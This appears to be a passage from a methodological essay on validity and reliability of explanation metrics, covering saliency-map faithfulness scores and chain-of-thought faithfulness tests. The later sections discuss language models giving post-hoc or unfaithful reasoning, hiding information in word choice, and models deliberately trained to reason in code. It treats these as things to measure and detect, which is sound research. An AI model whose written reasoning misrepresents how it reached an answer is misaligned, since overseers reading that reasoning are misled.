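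In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and career goals. The negligible correlations are evidence against the ambition interpretation, because a test of ambition should correlate with social class and career goals. A null correlation can therefore support a score's validity if theory predicts it.

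When two tests of the same property fail to correlate, the cause could be either test or the theory that links them. A human judgment isn't automatically the better measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people once judged temperature by touch. Thermometers agreed with touch only roughly, but people came to trust them more than touch because observers agreed on the readings and the readings revealed regularities, such as stable melting points.

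Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, write that every score reflects both a property and the method used to measure it. They describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. In one animal study they cite, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as the wheel's reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92. Hunger measured with the wheel and with a different apparatus correlated at only 0.48, so the wheel scores reflected the apparatus at least as much as the particular drive.

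Their solution was to measure several properties by several methods and compare all the correlations. The table is an invented example for saliency maps. A team scores many models' maps for faithfulness and tidiness. People rate both properties, and a program calculates a removal score for faithfulness and the compressed size of each map's image file for tidiness. The values in parentheses are reliabilities.

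| | Rated faithfulness | Rated tidiness | Removal score | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated faithfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Rated tidiness | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Removal score | 0.10 | 0.05 | (0.80) | |
| Compressibility | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske's criteria, applied to rated faithfulness, are:

- It should correlate substantially with faithfulness measured by the other method. Here the correlation is only 0.10.
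- That correlation should be higher than its correlation with a different property measured by the other method, which is 0.50.
- It should also be higher than its correlation with a different property measured by the same method, which is 0.75.
- The pattern of correlations between properties should be similar for all methods, which takes at least three properties to test.

The ratings are highly repeatable, but people seem to have rated tidy maps as faithful. If rated faithfulness correlates at 0.30 with model accuracy, and both measures have a reliability of 0.90, disattenuation gives 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.33. With enough models, the team could estimate this value very precisely, but it would mostly reflect how accuracy relates to tidiness.

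We can learn almost nothing about actual faithfulness from the ratings. If the removal score is valid, the noise-free correlation between rated and actual faithfulness is 0.10 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.12. The formula applied earlier to the 835 image classifiers then allows a correlation between accuracy and actual faithfulness anywhere from −0.90 to 0.98.

Ratings of different qualities often correlate in this way. Campbell and Fiske mention that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, an example of the halo effect. In machine learning, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that people's ratings of explanations on five qualities agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was 0.88). The researchers take this as a sign of one underlying sense of quality, but it could also be a halo effect, since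 each person gave all five ratings. Agreement between different raters was much lower.

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought this framework into machine learning to examine measures of fairness. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists the seven kinds of validity they describe, including convergent validity and discriminant validity, which concerns what else a score captures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's matrix to 56 AI benchmarks to check whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

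### Three reliability tests for removal scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied psychologists' reliability tests to removal scores. They used 10,000 test images and one network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

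They tested three scores. One, described above, removes the most important pixels first. Another removes the least important pixels first, so a *smaller* drop in confidence is better. The third replaces single pixels and correlates each pixel's importance with the resulting change in confidence. The replacement was either the average color of the data or a random color.

For *inter-rater reliability*, they treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods. Krippendorff's α measures how well the rankings agree:

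α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. The table shows the results for the single-pixel score and for the other two after removing 100 pixels.

| Score | Average color | Random color | Average color, no edge detector | Random color, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
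| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. The best method for one image therefore does not reliably predict the best method for another.

*Inter-method reliability* measures whether the same images get high scores whichever saliency method produces the map. Without the edge detector, the average rank correlations were 0.47 to 0.67 for removing the most important pixels first and 0.13 to 0.18 for single pixels. Low correlations don't necessarily mean the score is flawed, because two methods may really fail on different images.

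*Internal consistency* here means how well different scores for the same maps correlate. The single-pixel score correlated at only 0.00 to 0.34 with the score from removing the most important pixels first. Two versions of the same score that differed only in the replacement color correlated at 0.57 to 0.77.

One score comes from removing the most important pixels first, and the other from removing the least important first. The two scores correlated at 0.11 to 0.77. A good map should score high on the first and low on the second, so the correlations should be negative unless one of the scores was reversed, which the paper doesn't mention. A likely reason for the positive correlations is that the network's confidence in some images falls sharply whichever pixels are removed, which raises both scores.

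### Precise averages with the wrong winner

Low agreement between images doesn't make the average scores noisy. Krippendorff's α behaves much like the reliability of a single rater, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate for averages. Even with the lowest α of 0.04, an average over 10,000 images has a reliability of

10,000 × 0.04 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.04) = 0.998

The confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow, but the best-scoring method changed with the details of the score. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced those pixels with the average color, and SHAP scored best if they used random colors. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods.

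An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it can't explain the network, and a valid faithfulness score should rank it last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it scored well because it marks large areas of uniform color as unimportant, and replacing those areas removes little information from the picture. Adding more test images would not correct the ranking.

The study covers one network and one set of images, and the researchers present it as an illustration that such scores *can* be unreliable. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, found similar disagreement. One faithfulness score had moderate rank correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two scores had none. Those two also showed no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods, so noise may explain their lack of correlation. *Faithful Faithfulness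 Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists choices that can affect the result, such as how many pixels researchers replace at once and whether they track confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

### Scores that are too easy to repeat

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the inter-rater and inter-method tests on newer scores. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes. A map that explains the target class should put its positive importance on the two target photographs and its negative importance on the others. They then defined scores such as

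precision = positive importance on target photographs / all positive importance

sensitivity = positive importance on target photographs / all importance on target photographs

The second formula counts negative importance by its size. Specificity is the share of importance on the other photographs that is negative.

The table gives Krippendorff's α for the network ResNet-50 and the four explanation methods that produce negative values.

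| Photographs | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two similar dog breeds | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Most of these values are much higher than those for the removal scores, and Fresz and colleagues conclude that their scores are reliable in most cases. The values for the older network VGG-11 are usually lower.

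The highest values are suspect, though. The researchers chose the two dog breeds because they expected networks to have trouble telling them apart, which should leave the maps close to random. That fits the low α for precision, but not the almost perfect consistency of sensitivity and specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on how much negative importance a method assigns overall. A map with the same positive value at every pixel has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 for every image, although it carries no information. One of the four methods, B-cos, produces hardly any negative values, and the imbalance was especially strong for the dogs. The α of 0.98 therefore probably reflects a consistent tendency of the methods rather than how well they explain the network. Precision is also flawed because, as the researchers note, a map that highlights a single pixel can get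 a perfect score.

In the inter-method test, most rank correlations were below 0.8. For the cats and cars, the highest was 0.54 and most were close to zero, so different methods scored poorly on different images.

### Accuracy and overlap on birds and trees

Jia, Frank and colleagues report a strong correlation between accuracy and explanation quality in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, unlike the many null results in this field. They trained seven networks on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and on 534 images with or without kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. They made saliency maps with four methods and scored each map with the same kind of AUC that Haab and colleagues used for attention weights, treating the pixels inside the marked region as the important items.

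The table gives the correlations across the seven networks, with approximate 95% intervals. The last column gives the correlations for birds when AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate network, is left out.

| Map method | Trees | Birds | Birds without AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.74 (−0.03 to 0.96) | 0.56 (−0.33 to 0.92) | −0.03 |
| Saliency | 0.70 (−0.12 to 0.95) | 0.62 (−0.25 to 0.94) | 0.13 |
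| GradientShap | 0.67 (−0.17 to 0.95) | 0.52 (−0.39 to 0.91) | −0.52 |
| Backpropagation | 0.79 (0.08 to 0.97) | 0.75 (−0.01 to 0.96) | 0.15 |

Only one of the eight correlations is significant. On the birds, AlexNet was right 49.5% of the time and the other networks 61% to 77%, and the positive relation disappears when AlexNet is excluded. Six networks are too few to rule out a relation among the better ones, but the evidence for a relation comes almost entirely from AlexNet.

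The tree correlations stay between 0.67 and 0.74 without AlexNet. But the most accurate network classified only six more of the 108 tree test images correctly than the least accurate one, so luck could account for part of the differences in accuracy.

Jia and colleagues also correlated accuracy with overlap over 50 rounds of training. All 56 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.21 to 0.97. Accuracy normally rises during training, so these correlations mainly show that overlap tends to rise too.

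Even a reliable correlation would not establish what overlap measures, because overlap depends on whether the network relies on the object, whether the map shows what the network relies on, and how closely the marked region fits the relevant evidence. Experts selected the pixels for the trees, but the "expert explanations" for the birds are boxes around the birds, which include some background.

Overlap is therefore higher for networks that use the cues people expect. If accurate networks rely more on the bird and less on the branches around it, their overlap will be higher even if their maps are no more faithful. A network that recognized kahikatea by the surrounding vegetation could be highly accurate and have a perfectly faithful map, yet have low overlap. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the opposite mistake, in which people accept a map because it highlights the object, even though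 the network uses something else.

The researchers partly intend this, since they call an explanation good if it rests on reasonable evidence, so the score measures the quality of the evidence the network uses as well as the map. For the trees, they also used the overlap score to help pick the best version of each network from its 50 rounds of training, with a validation set of about 53 images. At the best weighting, combining validation accuracy with overlap improved test accuracy for six of the seven networks, by less than one percentage point. They found that weighting on the test images, so the gain may be partly luck. If the gain is real, it shows that overlap can help predict accuracy, which is different from measuring how well a map explains the network.

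### When performance means a person's performance

Other researchers have asked whether maps with better scores help people more. In these studies, "performance" means the accuracy of a person, or of a person and a model working together, so a null correlation doesn't conflict with a positive one between overlap and model accuracy.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a network had labelled images correctly. Participants saw each image with the network's label and confidence score, and most also saw a heatmap or similar example images. On ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the network, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the image, label and confidence score. People who saw three similar training images were right 76.1% of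 the time.

The researchers then correlated three overlap scores with accuracy for 150 images per dataset. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for another map method on both datasets. The interval around 0.22 runs from 0.06 to 0.37, so that correlation is weak but probably not zero.

Noise may hide a stronger relation. Only about two people saw each image with a given map, so the accuracy for a single image is very uncertain. With Grad-CAM maps, people accepted 98% of the correct labels for easy images, 90% for medium ones and 79% for hard ones. If all images within each group were equally difficult, these gaps would imply a reliability of about 0.06 for one answer and 0.11 for two. The corrected correlation would then be 0.22 / √0.11 = 0.66. Images surely differ in difficulty within the groups too, which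 would raise the reliability and shrink the correction, but the data don't show by how much.

The accuracy scores also have a validity problem, because Nguyen and colleagues calculated these correlations only for images that the network had labeled correctly, where the right answer is always to accept the label. A map that made people accept every label would give them perfect accuracy on these images. On the dog photographs, one map method raised the share of correct labels that people accepted from 75% to 79%, but it lowered the share of wrong labels they rejected from 42% to 32%. A better test would correlate the maps' scores with people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

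### Predicting what the model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding more directly. Its 1,150 participants saw images with a model's predictions, and most also saw saliency maps. They then had to predict the model's output, right or wrong, for new images without maps. The paper defines the *utility* of a map method as the accuracy of people trained with its maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without maps.

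In one task, the model separated huskies from wolves using the image background. The other tasks involved two plant families with similar leaves and two species of fox that the model often confused. As a control, some participants saw heatmaps that did not depend on the model.

| Map method | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
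| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Saliency maps clearly helped people discover that the model relied on the background, helped somewhat in the leaf task and didn't help in the fox task. The researchers compared the maps' usefulness with a removal score and found a weak relation, "if maybe anti-correlated", but the main text gives no coefficient. They warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness.

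The data can't support that warning. Each task has only six map methods, as few points as in the comparison of vision transformers. Combining the two tasks where maps helped gives 12 points. Even if these are independent, an observed correlation of zero would have an interval of ±0.57.

The utility scores are also much more reliable for some tasks than for others. In each task, about 30 people each answered 21 test questions for each method, giving roughly 630 answers per method. If chance variation in those answers were the only source of noise, the reliabilities would be about 0.93 for wolves, 0.54 for leaves and 0.24 for foxes. Differences between people would lower them further. A null correlation on the fox task is therefore uninformative.

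A method's usefulness may vary by dataset. Across the six methods, utility on the wolves correlates at only 0.18 with utility on the leaves. A removal score that predicted one well could hardly predict the other well, unless noise or the small number of methods explains the low correlation.

Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail in the fox task because they show which parts of an image influence the model but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know what about the ears distinguishes them to the model. The highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike in the fox task than in the others. But this comparison depends mainly on differences between only three tasks, so the explanation is plausible but has not yet been tested.

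Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, had 62 people identify angry and happy faces from the pixels that three saliency methods marked as important. They report that automatic scores neither ranked the methods consistently nor represented their usefulness to people. These scores measured how well a network recognized the same partly hidden faces. But even with the faces fully visible, the network was right only 59% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. Its performance on partly hidden faces was therefore weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

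### What faithfulness scores are for

Even strong evidence of no correlation with usefulness wouldn't show that removal scores are invalid. They are meant to measure whether a map matches the model, and a map can match the model without helping people. Colin, Fel and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that lists all of a model's parameters. It would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the model's behavior.

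Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning implies that a missing correlation counts against a score only if theory predicts that correlation. A saliency map's usefulness depends partly on how easily people can read it, what they already know and what the task requires. Even if a map must be faithful to be useful, faithfulness could correlate weakly with usefulness among maps that are all reasonably faithful.

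The same defense applies to low correlations between removal and overlap scores. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new map method, reports both kinds of score and notes that a map can be faithful but poorly localized if the model relies on context. An auditor looking for a model that relies on context would want the faithful map. The null results are a problem mainly for developers who choose maps for doctors or other users by removal scores alone.

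This defense doesn't establish that removal scores measure faithfulness. Images with many replaced pixels look unlike the training images, so the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, add that removal scores can favor explanation methods that make the same assumptions. Occlusion, for example, works almost the same way as the test: it covers parts of an image and records the change in output. A high score may then reflect what Campbell and Fiske would call a shared method rather than a shared property.

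Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative for data in tables. It measures how accurately one can predict the model's output from the features an explanation marks as most important, across real, unaltered data. Colin, Fel and colleagues asked people to do something close to this, so in theory the measure should correlate with their human scores. Testing this would require many more than six explanation methods, and enough answers per method to make the human scores reliable.

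## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores that depend on accuracy

Removal tests also exist for text. Language models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called *chain-of-thought* reasoning, before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate on hard problems, and people can read the reasoning to check how a model arrived at a diagnosis or a piece of code. That check is only useful if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. A model can also choose an answer first and then write a justification for it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning.

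Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so they remove or alter its written reasoning and record how often the answer changes. But if the model can answer correctly without the reasoning, its answer will stay the same. The score therefore depends on accuracy, which makes a correlation between the two hard to interpret.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

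Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. To test for post-hoc reasoning, they cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They also reworded the beginning of the reasoning to check whether the model hides information in its choice of words, and replaced the whole text with dots to check whether the extra computation alone helps. They found little sign of either of these last two effects.

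The next table gives their results for a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The two scores are roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake, averaged over the places where they did so. Higher values are meant to indicate more faithful reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added |
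|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 68% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Across the eight benchmarks, accuracy without reasoning correlates at −0.94 with the first score (95% interval −0.99 to −0.70) and at −0.95 with the second. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

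They also write that the first score shows "little correlation" with the gain from reasoning, and infer that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The correlation in the table is 0.72, but it drops to −0.10 without AQuA. Eight benchmarks are too few to show whether the score and the gain are correlated.

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler score, the share of answers that change when the model answers without reasoning. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answers more often than one with 175 billion on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than any other size on six of those. When the task was addition, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. The paper concludes that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a task, and that smaller models may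 be the better choice when faithfulness matters.

### What happens when the answer options move

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with three families of openly available models (Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia). Their unfaithfulness score is the share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning. For Pythia, the score was high for the smallest models, then dropped and rose slightly as model size increased, a V shape similar to the one Lanham and colleagues had found.

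The smallest Pythia models had high scores because they nearly always picked the same letter, whatever the question. When Bentham and colleagues put the options in a different order for the two conditions, picking the same letter no longer meant giving the same answer. The table shows the effect on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, original order | Same answer, options reordered |
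|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 22.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 25.5% | 90.9% | 26.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.4% | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.8% | 75.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.1% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |

Their main correction keeps the order the same in both conditions and divides by the model's tendency to repeat a letter:

normalized unfaithfulness = share of answers that stay the same / share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled

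The divisor compares two shares, both taken from answers given without reasoning. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score (an absolute correlation of about 0.16) and 74% of the variance in the normalized score (about 0.86). With reordered options, accuracy explained 86.2% (about 0.93). Models with higher accuracy looked less faithful.

Part of the 0.86 comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A has a divisor of 1. A model that recognizes the right answer wherever it appears repeats a letter only about one time in four after the shuffle, so its divisor is 0.25. If 90% of its answers stay the same, its normalized score is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The divisor falls as ability rises, which pushes the normalized score up. Reordering the options between conditions avoids this, though Bentham and colleagues point out that it changes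 both the order and the reasoning at once.

For the three Llama 2 models on the eight benchmarks, the published figures give a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and the original score. The original correlation was only 0.16, low enough that a reader could take it for independence. It was this low because the researchers pooled weak models, which kept their answers because they repeated letters, with strong models, which kept theirs because they were right.

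The tables also contain an apparent error. On ARC-Easy, three FLAN-T5 models of very different sizes have identical figures to two decimal places. The 0.92 for Llama 2 doesn't depend on those rows.

### How ability limits the score

Suppose a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, as on ARC-Easy in the first table. It is wrong on at most 4% of questions in each condition, so it must be right both times on at least 92%, and those answers are the same. In general,

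share of answers that change ≤ 2 − accuracy without reasoning − accuracy with reasoning

On ARC-Easy, no more than 8% of answers can change, even if every sentence of the reasoning is faithful. AQuA, where the accuracies are 28% and 43%, has no such limit.

The score also falls with ability well below this limit. Suppose a share f of a model's reasoning is faithful, and the model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions. When it knows the answer, faithful reasoning may simply state the remembered fact, and removing it changes nothing. When it doesn't, faithful reasoning determines the answer. Without that reasoning the model guesses, and one guess in four matches its earlier answer. Unfaithful reasoning never affects the answer. Then

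score = (1 − k) × f × 0.75

Let f be 0.8 for every model. A model that knows 20% of the answers scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. One that knows 50% scores 0.30, and one that knows 90% scores 0.06. The score falls by seven eighths from the first model to the third, although all three are equally faithful.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern across languages. They gave four small models the same questions in eight languages and changed one word of the reasoning to its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, the change affected the model's confidence in its answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. Among such questions with valid responses in both languages, 80 answers changed in Yoruba but not in English, and 9 changed in English but not in Yoruba. On mathematics and logic questions,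 the counts were 73 and 40.

Resck and colleagues describe this as faithfulness rising where models know less, but the same numbers could arise if faithfulness were equal in all languages and only k differed. Neither explanation is complete, because less confident answers did not depend more on the reasoning within a language. Only 35% of responses in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the two sets of responses may also differ in other ways.

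### How a strong relation can turn into a null

The formula can also hide a real relation. Suppose that more capable models are more faithful:

| Share of answers known (k) | Accuracy without reasoning | Faithful reasoning (f) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Accuracy and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.97 across the four models, but all four get the same score. In a real study, small measurement errors would make the scores differ slightly, and the expected correlation between the scores and accuracy would be about zero.

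Testing more questions reduces each score's standard error, from about 0.012 with 1,000 questions to about 0.0004 with a million, but the scores still settle on 0.18 instead of f. Repeating the test gives the same result because the models can still answer the same questions.

A highly reliable faithfulness score can still depend on accuracy. Bentham and colleagues ran the Llama 2 models on the original questions and again with the answer options shuffled, using the same shuffled order with and without reasoning. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the faithfulness scores from the original and shuffled questions have an ICC of 0.98. The effect of ability recurs in every repetition, so it counts as part of the true score.

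For the same reason, measuring accuracy and faithfulness on separate questions isn't enough. Using separate questions removes the luck that both scores would otherwise share, as in the formula for shared error, but a model that knows more answers in one half of a benchmark will usually know more in the other half too.

As with shared error, disattenuation can't recover the hidden relation, and it makes a spurious one larger. For example, the score's dependence on ability might produce a correlation of −0.50 even though faithfulness is unrelated to accuracy. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, disattenuation would change this to −0.50 / √0.54 = −0.68.

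### Whether different scores agree

Researchers still use these tests. *CASE* (2026) proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, and one of its four measures of success is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing scores as proxies because there is no gold standard to check them against.

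Faithfulness scores correlate well when researchers calculate them from the same test. Resck and colleagues compared three versions of their score: the drop in the answer's probability, the drop in its log probability, and whether the answer changed. All correlations across responses were at least 0.67. This is weak evidence of validity because all three versions compare the same model outputs before and after the same edit. The four models were less consistent in which languages and subjects had the most faithful reasoning, with average correlations of 0.10 to 0.52.

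Scores from different methods agree much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a score based on whether features inside the model cause the answer. For one model on LogiQA, this score had rank correlations of about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn what the reasoning states, and 0.30 with a score based on the model's internal circuits. The paper describes this weak agreement as expected because the methods test different things. Noise could also lower the correlations, and results from one model on one benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

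The relation with model size can change sign. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text to change their own prediction about it. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This score also depends on ability, but here ability raises the score, because editing a text well is a skill.

Another common test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it when the hint changes the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava compare this test with other scores, including on models trained specifically to reason at length. They report that much of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other scores, more than half of it for some models. The two kinds of test can disagree because reasoning can leave out a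 hint and still determine the answer. Results also depend on what counts as a mention. In one example from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the rate of faithful reasoning ranges from 69.7% to 82.6% depending on how strict the classifier is.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for hidden biases and illogical shortcuts instead of removing the reasoning. In those tests, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not completely faithful. These results don't contradict Lanham and colleagues' numbers, but they make it hard to claim that more capable models are less faithful in general.

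### Comparing the scores with human judgments

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several scores with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning by four models. Annotators labeled 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of the reasoning behind right answers, so anything that predicts wrong answers will also predict these labels. Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful reasoning gave an AUC of 0.696. Among the automatic scores, only a language model that judged the reasoning directly did better (0.782).

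One of the scores measures how much the probability of the answer changes when single steps are removed. Its AUC was 0.349, so faithful reasoning got the higher score in only about 35% of pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Differences in accuracy don't fully explain this, because the AUC was still 0.333 among right answers alone. Among wrong answers it was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance.

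Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover when a step is missing, while an answer attached to a made-up justification depends more on the exact text. Among right answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for post-hoc reasoning, which fits this account. However, the annotators couldn't see inside the models either, and they may have been quicker to call reasoning unfaithful when it led to a wrong answer. That would make correctness look more informative than it is.

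### Making room for the answer to change

Researchers can hold accuracy fixed by splitting the results by correctness, as Angdembay and colleagues did, or by comparing models that are equally accurate without reasoning. Neither method can directly show whether faithfulness is related to accuracy, because a correlation can only be measured if accuracy varies. To avoid this problem, researchers could choose test questions on which all the models do equally badly without reasoning, and measure the models' general ability on a different benchmark.

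Statistically adjusting for accuracy is less promising. In Bentham and colleagues' test with reordered options, accuracy explained 86.2% of the variance in the faithfulness score, leaving 13.8%. If the original score has a reliability of 0.95, noise accounts for 5 of those 13.8 percentage points, and the adjusted score has a reliability of 8.8 / 13.8 = 0.64. With an original reliability of 0.90, that would drop to 0.28.

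Choosing questions on which the model's answer has room to change is better, but the choice can determine the score. If researchers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong without reasoning and right with it, removing the reasoning changes every answer, so the score is 100% by construction. They could still select questions this way and then use a different test, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning.

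In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) chose three kinds of puzzle that a small model solved 15% to 18% of the time without reasoning and 92.5% to 100% of the time with it. On such tasks, more than 80% of answers can change. They then trained copies of another model to have known faults. One learned to write reasoning for an answer already in its prompt, one to reason in a code, and one to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle.

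Their necessity score compares the probability of the answer with reasoning, p, and without it, q:

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Necessity is 0 if removing the reasoning doesn't change the probability, and 0.88 if removing it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2. The score fell as the first copy learned to justify given answers, so it detected the post-hoc reasoning. But that was an easy case, because the prompt still contained the answer after the researchers removed the reasoning. The score is also very sensitive to small changes near certainty. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a necessity of 0.83, although the model would nearly always give the same answer without reasoning.

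Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran a harder test in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. In one copy Rihanna is a researcher and in the other she is a lawyer, so both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the matching explanation a higher score, and a random one would do so half the time. Both explanations are scored on the same model and answer, so differences in accuracy can't affect the comparison.

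None of the seven scores beat 50% for both models on all four tasks. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the right explanation 82% of the time for one model's fact-checking answers and 28% of the time for the other's. Rewording did best, scoring significantly above 50% in five of eight cases. Some of the failures may come from the test setup rather than the scores, because the models didn't always adopt the false facts, especially in a task about capital cities. Yes-or-no scores are also at a disadvantage because Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the wrong explanation was rated higher.

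*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) ran a simpler check by scoring two models that an outside criterion had already ranked by faithfulness. All of its scores separated the two models, but one, which measured how necessary the reasoning was, ranked them in the wrong order. A test that only looks for a significant difference would have missed this error.

Some scores try to avoid the problem by not treating a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes inserting words into the question and correlating whether each word changes the answer with whether the explanation mentions it. But the highest possible correlation still depends on how often answers change. If explanations mention 30% of the inserted words and 20% of the words change the answer, the correlation can reach 0.76. If only 2% change the answer, it can't exceed 0.22,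 even when the explanation mentions every word that changed the answer. A model could therefore look less faithful just because its answers are harder to change.

### Detecting reasoning the model doesn't need

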